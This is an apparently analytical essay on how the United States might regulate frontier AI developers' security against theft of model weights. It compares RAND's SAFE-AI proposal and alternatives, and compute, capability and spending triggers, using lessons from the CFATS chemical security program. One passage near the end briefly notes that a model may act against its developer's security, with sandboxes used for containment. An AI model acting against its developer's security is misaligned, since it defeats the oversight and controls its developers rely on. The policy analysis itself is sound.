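SAFE-AI's tiers are cruder than those of CFATS. CFATS considered the harm an attack might do as well as the quantity of a chemical, but SAFE-AI uses only computing power, the equivalent of quantity. One advantage of computing power, which RAND calls a proxy for a model's capabilities, is that a company can estimate it before training begins. But the middle tier spans a factor of 1,000, and two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in what a thief could do with them.

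The lack of staff vetting is surprising because Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders. RAND discusses giving AI companies access to government screening programs, but as part of a voluntary alternative. Congress could combine the two.

### RAND's three alternatives

Mitch and colleagues did not recommend SAFE-AI over everything else. They set out three other approaches that would impose less on companies.

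Under a plan called SecureAI, a developer would need authorization before federal agencies could use its models. The plan would extend an existing program for approving cloud computing services, and the White House budget office could start it with a policy memorandum, without waiting for a new law. Developers would hire an accredited outside assessor and submit a security plan. An authorization might last two years, and an agency could suspend or revoke it if the developer failed to fix a problem.

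The requirements would depend on the government's data and decisions instead of the model's size. A model that handled personnel records might need Levels 1 to 3, while one that analyzed top secret intelligence would need Level 5. That is stricter than SAFE-AI, which goes no higher than Level 4. But developers could avoid the Level 5 requirement by declining such government work.

**Certification by the industry.** Developers would set up a Frontier AI Security Standards Organization to write requirements, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. It could withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons. RAND's own cases suggest that industry certification might not be enough. The electricity industry ran a voluntary system for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. The industry's standards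 body then asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005.

Under **voluntary cooperation**, the government would help developers without requiring anything of them. It could develop technical standards, share threat intelligence, test defenses on request, and help vet staff. Some interviewees complained that the information they received through existing efforts was not always useful and that too many agencies were involved.

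RAND ranked the four approaches as follows. In the last column, "high" means a light burden.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

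The first two columns are identical. RAND had no data on which regimes provide the best security, so it inferred security mostly from legal power and coverage. It reasoned that a law binding every high-risk developer should protect more models than a scheme companies may ignore. The inference is reasonable but assumes that the government would write good requirements and judge plans competently.

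Mitch and colleagues raise that doubt themselves. The government may lack the expertise to keep up with AI, and companies may do only the minimum if they feel that outsiders have imposed the rules. An industry body might find cheaper measures that work better, since the most difficult protections are not always the most effective. RAND concludes that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become. The more someone expects catastrophic harm, the more reason they have to accept SAFE-AI's burdens over a lighter scheme.

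### Newer proposals

Later proposals agree more on the need for federal rules than on what those rules should contain. ARI argued in November 2025 that a federal law should not simply copy SB 53. It wanted agencies to have the power to start a formal process for setting standards, including minimum safety measures, and to enforce them. That would supply the minimum that the state laws lack and resembles SAFE-AI's baseline.

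OpenAI, which such a law would cover, supported California's two auditing laws in September 2026 and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua. Capability-based rules would presumably regulate models based on what they can do, not on how much computing power their training used. That could correct the crudest part of SAFE-AI's tiers, but someone would have to test each model before deciding how well its developer must protect it.

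The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the same two laws. It objected to California creating a separate system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing. SAFE-AI would partly address this complaint by setting one national rule, but its baseline depends on the same unfinished standards.

Newsom has also called for federal regulation. In 2024 he vetoed a broader AI safety bill because, he said, it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. SAFE-AI is open to the same objection, but less so for theft than for ordinary use, because a thief can use a model for dangerous work even if the company it was stolen from used it only for harmless work.

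## Which lessons from CFATS carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

The lessons from CFATS about running a regulator carry over well. An agency needs skilled reviewers before it asks for security plans, and it has to check what companies report about themselves. The program's method for deciding which facilities were dangerous carries over less well, because nobody can measure the danger of an AI model the way an inspector can weigh chemicals. Frontier developers are also far fewer than chemical facilities, and their products change much faster.

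### Measuring danger without a scale

CFATS started from chemical quantities that anyone could check with a scale, such as 10,000 pounds of butane, while AI laws start from the number of computing operations used to train a model, which is a weaker guide to danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail against this measure in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they think this one is getting worse. Their main example is SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No research had linked that number to catastrophic risk, and most supporters defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

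A threshold based on training does not count the computing power a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

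These models are now old, but the argument does not depend on them. It may be even stronger for theft, because a small, capable model needs fewer chips to run, so more thieves could use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not make this point, as they are concerned with dangerous capabilities in general.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include generating artificial training data, or work repeated after a training run fails. A covered model might also help invent a more efficient design for a smaller model, which would fall below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever count exempted them.

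CFATS had similar trouble even with physical quantities, until DHS began calculating the area at risk itself instead of asking companies to do it. An AI regulator could do the same by collecting the basic facts about each training run and calculating the computing power itself. The figures would then be comparable, though computing power would be no better a measure of danger.

Defenders of compute thresholds argue, with good reason, that a developer can estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts, and so knows in time that it must protect the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today, and that nobody has found a better technical proxy. But they expect a fixed threshold to eventually cover too many models for a small regulator to give each enough attention.

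A law could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities, but then a developer could avoid it by not looking for them. CFATS had a similar flaw, because DHS verified answers only from facilities it had already judged high-risk. Capabilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the protection should already be in place.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect spending to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators to follow.

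Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the worst failures occur in a developer's operations rather than in a model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or a developer might hire someone without proper checks who then sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

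For theft this seems right, since a thief breaks into a company's buildings and networks, which usually hold several models. CFATS also supports this approach, because it used the chemical to decide which sites to regulate but required a security plan that covered the gates, staff and records of the whole site. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar hybrid for AI, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. They think it would keep some of the faults of compute thresholds but could be a sensible intermediate step.

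| What triggers the law | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer can estimate it in advance | Misses progress that comes from other methods |
| Dangerous capabilities | Closest to the actual harm | Rewards developers that do not look for them |
| Research spending | Easy to follow, and suits rules for the whole company | Misses dangerous models made cheaply |
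| Either compute or spending | Harder for a dangerous developer to escape | Covers more companies, and the regulator must check both |

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier.

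The CFATS record suggests that this gap matters. A small rural distributor could rank as a higher risk than a much larger plant because a thief could use the distributor's chemicals anywhere. A company that trained a dangerous model for $300 million would pose a similar problem, and the $1 billion trigger would miss it. This is a reason to prefer the either-or trigger, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention but do not endorse. That trigger would also cover some of the start-ups that California's revenue test misses.

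The choice matters because companies write their policies around legal definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, covers the models that California and the European Union define as frontier or systemically risky, and both definitions rely on training compute.

### Few developers, but also few experts

About 3,500 facilities had a final tier under CFATS in January 2013. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI, and Mitch and colleagues infer that so few would allow more direct and tailored oversight. With so few companies, a backlog of 3,000 unread plans like the one under CFATS could not form. A frontier developer is also unlikely to go unnoticed for years, as the fertilizer business in West, Texas, did, because training a frontier model takes so much money and equipment.

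If a regulator assigned five specialists to each of ten developers, it would need 50 people, a fifth of ISCD's full-time staff in 2010. But ISCD's main problem was that it had too few people who could judge a plan and lacked a workable process for doing so. An AI regulator would need people who understand both how intelligence agencies break into networks and how developers train models. Developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect technical competence in government to remain scarce.

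Congress could avoid one of the mistakes of 2006 by funding the specialists before setting the deadline for plans. It would also have to keep funding them. Mitch and colleagues report that the office that enforces the health data rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

Regulating only a few companies creates difficulties that CFATS did not face. An official who reviews the same developer for years, and might like to work there one day, may find it hard to reject its plan. Rotating reviewers would help, but each change would lose some of the reviewer's knowledge of the developer. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because a well-informed reader of SAFE-AI's yearly list of common weaknesses could often guess which of the ten companies had them.

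The number of places to protect may also differ from the number of developers. If a developer lets another company host its model, a thief may be able to get the same weights there. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) urges governments to require security from services that host and run AI models as well as from developers. A law that covered only developers could leave a gap like the one CFATS left for water treatment works.

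One complaint about CFATS was that small distributors had no specialists to write a plan, and Mitch and colleagues found the same problem among small health care providers. This problem should matter much less for frontier AI developers, many of which have both the money and the technical staff.

### Keeping reviews shorter than a model's life

The first CFATS approvals took years, and even after the process improved, officials expected a review to take about six months. By comparison, o3-mini caught up with o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. If every model needed its own approved plan, developers would often replace a model before the government finished reviewing its plan.

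Much of a security plan does not depend on the model, though. Rules about who may enter a data center, or how the company checks new employees, can stay the same through several generations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers make disclosures at regular intervals and when they take a major decision, so that no one has to define what counts as a new model. The same timetable would also suit security plans. Each company would have one plan and amend it when it moved its weights to a new site or expected a large jump in capability. Officials would then review the change rather than the whole plan.

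Some duties will still apply to a particular model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If an official also had to approve those documents, a six-month review would halt the training run for that long.

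The regulator would then come under pressure to let companies go ahead anyway. Mitch and colleagues describe this in the federal program that authorizes cloud services, where delays led some agencies to use services without authorization. CFATS avoided the problem by letting facilities operate while they waited for DHS to approve their site security plans, but the plans were not binding until then, so some facilities went years without an enforceable plan.

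A legal deadline for the government would help only if the law also settled what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would let through plans that nobody had read, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency stop a company's work by doing nothing. Either outcome would be less harmful if some minimum measures applied from the first day, without anyone's approval.

### Can anyone test whether a developer would keep out a capable state?

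The lessons of CFATS carry over only in part. Under SAFE-AI, government hackers would test developers' defenses. Breaking in would prove that the defenses have a hole, but failing would show only that this team did not find a way in with the time and methods it had.

A foreign intelligence service has more options, such as bribing or threatening an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, or using a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Official testers could imitate some of these tactics, but they would not blackmail a real engineer, and they may not want to reveal their most valuable secret methods in a routine exercise.

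An official learns more from varying security tests than from repeating them. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a developer's defenses contain a hole, and that a good team would find it half the time. The official should lower the estimate to about 67 percent after one test that finds nothing, and to about 33 percent after three. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the hole. If the team's methods can never reveal it, as with a bribed administrator, the estimate should stay at 80 percent no matter how many tests the team runs.

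Testing still has value despite these limits, and in some ways it would be easier than at a chemical plant. A badly run test at an AI developer might ruin an expensive training run, but it would not release toxic gas. Testers could also avoid putting the model weights at risk by trying to steal a dummy file of the same size.

A law could also require an outcome that someone can check. "Keep out a sophisticated state" is too vague, like the "very low" probabilities in the CFATS guidance, because it doesn't define when a developer has clearly failed. A better requirement might be that a skilled team, starting with an ordinary employee's access, fail to copy the dummy file within 30 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mock attacks are a precedent for testing the whole defense at once. Developers would prepare for the test, so the regulator would have to change the scenario and sometimes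 keep it secret.

A written plan cannot fill the remaining gap. OpenAI acknowledges that safety arguments for AI training are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable. OpenAI is discussing the risks of training in general, and protecting a file from theft may be a more familiar problem. Still, an approved plan would mainly show that experts found the developer's reasoning convincing.

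### Fixed minimums under flexible goals

The best argument for outcome-based rules is that developers know their own systems better than any official, and attackers change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a list. Some experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that fixed rules ignored differences between organizations. A cybersecurity expert also warned that companies start ticking boxes and assume this makes them secure. Unlike many chemical distributors, frontier developers have the specialists to design their own protection. Flexibility may also save money, as CISA believed it did under CFATS.

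The case for prescriptive rules is stronger in AI than it was for chemicals. Mitch and colleagues observe that fixed rules can work well where companies run similar systems, as in card payment processing. One security manager told them that the detailed rules for handling classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little doubt. Frontier developers are probably much more alike than refineries and university laboratories are, since they all keep large files in data centers and must give some staff access to them.

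Competition adds another reason. Mitch and colleagues argue that a developer in a race may spend too little on security if it believes its rivals are doing the same. A common rule reduces that concern, especially if compliance is easy to verify. A developer can be fairly confident that an inspector will notice whether a rival has installed a required access control, but less confident that two inspectors will agree on what counts as "vigorous" security.

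The two approaches can work together. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed grouping a developer's safety and security work into broad functions with outcomes for each, backed by a detailed catalog of measures. They based the idea on a federal cybersecurity catalog with about 1,000 entries, and knew of no equivalent for AI at the time. They also warned that broad functions alone can make it hard to set priorities or see which threats remain uncovered. SAFE-AI would require such a mix by placing fixed measures under its outcomes.

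The CFATS record also supports a mix, although neither group of researchers draws on it in detail. Reviewers spent years judging entire plans, and inspectors later found sites without basic protections that the plans had promised. If a short list of measures were compulsory, inspectors could catch such omissions quickly and leave the harder questions to specialists.

The list of compulsory measures should stay short. The 157 measures in CISA's expedited program had to be strict because a company could win approval from a form alone. If inspectors visit every developer and also judge the outcomes, the compulsory measures can be more modest. The law could also let a company use a different measure if it shows the same result, as the payment card rules do.

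Reviewers might treat the minimum as the whole standard. Early CFATS reviewers turned 18 flexible goals into a checklist because nobody had told them how to judge a plan, and reviewers given an actual checklist would be even more likely to look no further. Officials would need clear authority to reject a plan that meets every item on the list but would not stop the attacker named in the rule. They would also have to revise the list often, unlike DHS, which left its cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than ten years.

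### A theft that nobody can undo

Stolen chemicals are limited in quantity, and the police may recover them before anyone uses them. A thief can make any number of copies of stolen model weights, though, so the developer can never be sure of recovering them all. Fining the developer after the theft may persuade other companies to be careful, but it won't recover the copies.

Delays in installing protection, which were common under CFATS, are therefore more serious for AI developers. A late camera at a chemical plant ended the danger from the delay if nobody had attacked in the meantime, but protection installed after someone has copied a model's weights is too late for that model. The most important measures should be working before a training run produces anything worth stealing. The 30 days that SAFE-AI might allow for fixing a critical failure seem too long, unless the company can take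 the weights offline during the repair.

CFATS's most solid achievement, the removal of dangerous chemicals, carries over only partly. A factory could often hold less of a chemical or switch to a less dangerous one, but an AI developer can't give up the model it sells. It can keep fewer copies, store them on fewer machines, delete versions it no longer needs and limit access to the rest. A regulator could reward these steps with lighter inspections, much as DHS moved facilities to a lower tier when they reduced their stocks.

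A stolen model loses its commercial and military advantage as other models overtake it, whereas chlorine is just as poisonous after ten years. Security that delays a thief by a year may therefore be worth a lot to a developer. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so when better models exist.

Unlike a chemical, a model may act against its developer's security, so a security plan has to cover the model's behavior as well as outside attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes that contain models during research among the company's safeguards.

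### What only the government can hold or check

The intruder who entered the CFATS portal in 2024 reached a system that held information about the weak points of thousands of chemical sites. An AI regulator would hold fewer security plans, but each would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service. SAFE-AI would add the results of vulnerability scans and penetration tests, which a thief could use to decide where to start. In a different context, Ee and colleagues advised owners of databases of AI attack methods to consider limiting public access, because the information could help attackers. Limiting public access would not be enough to protect an AI regulator's files, since the intruder got into the CFATS portal even though it was never open to the public.

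The safest approach is probably to collect less information. Inspectors could read the most sensitive parts of a plan at the developer's offices, and the regulator could keep its test results on computers with no internet connection. These measures would slow comparisons between companies and make it harder for auditors to check the regulator's work. The inconvenience seems bearable with ten developers, but it would have been very expensive with several thousand chemical facilities. The regulator could also delete old assessments, and the law should require it to protect or destroy its records if the program ends.

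Vetting is different because only the government can search its own watchlists. Ball and Ramakrishnan list poor vetting among the dangers that model-based rules would miss. An AI law would need to give a federal agency clear authority to run the checks and give employees a way to challenge mistakes.

It would probably need different checks, too. If the ten developers had 30,000 employees with sensitive access, the CFATS rate of one watchlist match per 38,000 people would produce less than one match. Insiders at an AI company are more likely to be people who work for a foreign intelligence service or give in to its pressure, and a terrorist watchlist is not designed to find such people. Checks for foreign intelligence links would be more relevant but more intrusive, and could easily become unfair to employees born abroad.

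### Should an AI security law expire?

CFATS lapsed in 2023 after one senator objected to renewing it, even though the chemical industry supported the program. OpenAI has called on governments to set security requirements for developers, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that such support would not keep an AI law from expiring if legislators missed the deadline to renew it.

There is still a serious argument for an expiry date, because nobody knows how dangerous AI models will be in five years or whether training compute will still be a useful measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the answers to the main questions about AI regulation to change over time. OpenAI wants governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. Neither source asks for an expiry date, but a legislator who agrees with them might want one to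 force Congress to review the law, since agencies rarely volunteer that their own rules have stopped working.

CFATS gives this argument some support. In 2014 Congress replaced the crude, two-page original law with a better one, which it might not have done if the original had no end date. An end date also reassures legislators who are unsure about a program, and Congress might not have passed Section 550 without one.

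But most of the later renewals changed little beyond the date, so the expiry date only occasionally prompted the review its supporters wanted. The renewals also left companies unsure whether the rules would survive, and CISA lost most of its chemical security staff after the lapse, as critics of the expiry date had feared. An AI regulator might find its experts even harder to replace.

Congress could let only parts of an AI law expire. The compute threshold and the list of required measures might end after two years unless the regulator reissued them with an explanation, while the authority to inspect developers, vet their staff and protect stored plans would continue. The regulator could still reissue old rules without much thought, so an outside auditor such as GAO should report on them first. Congress would also lose some of its power to force changes, because nothing important would stop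 if Congress did not act. Some legislators would refuse to give an agency permanent authority over such a young industry, and a law that needed their votes might have to include an expiry date for the whole program.
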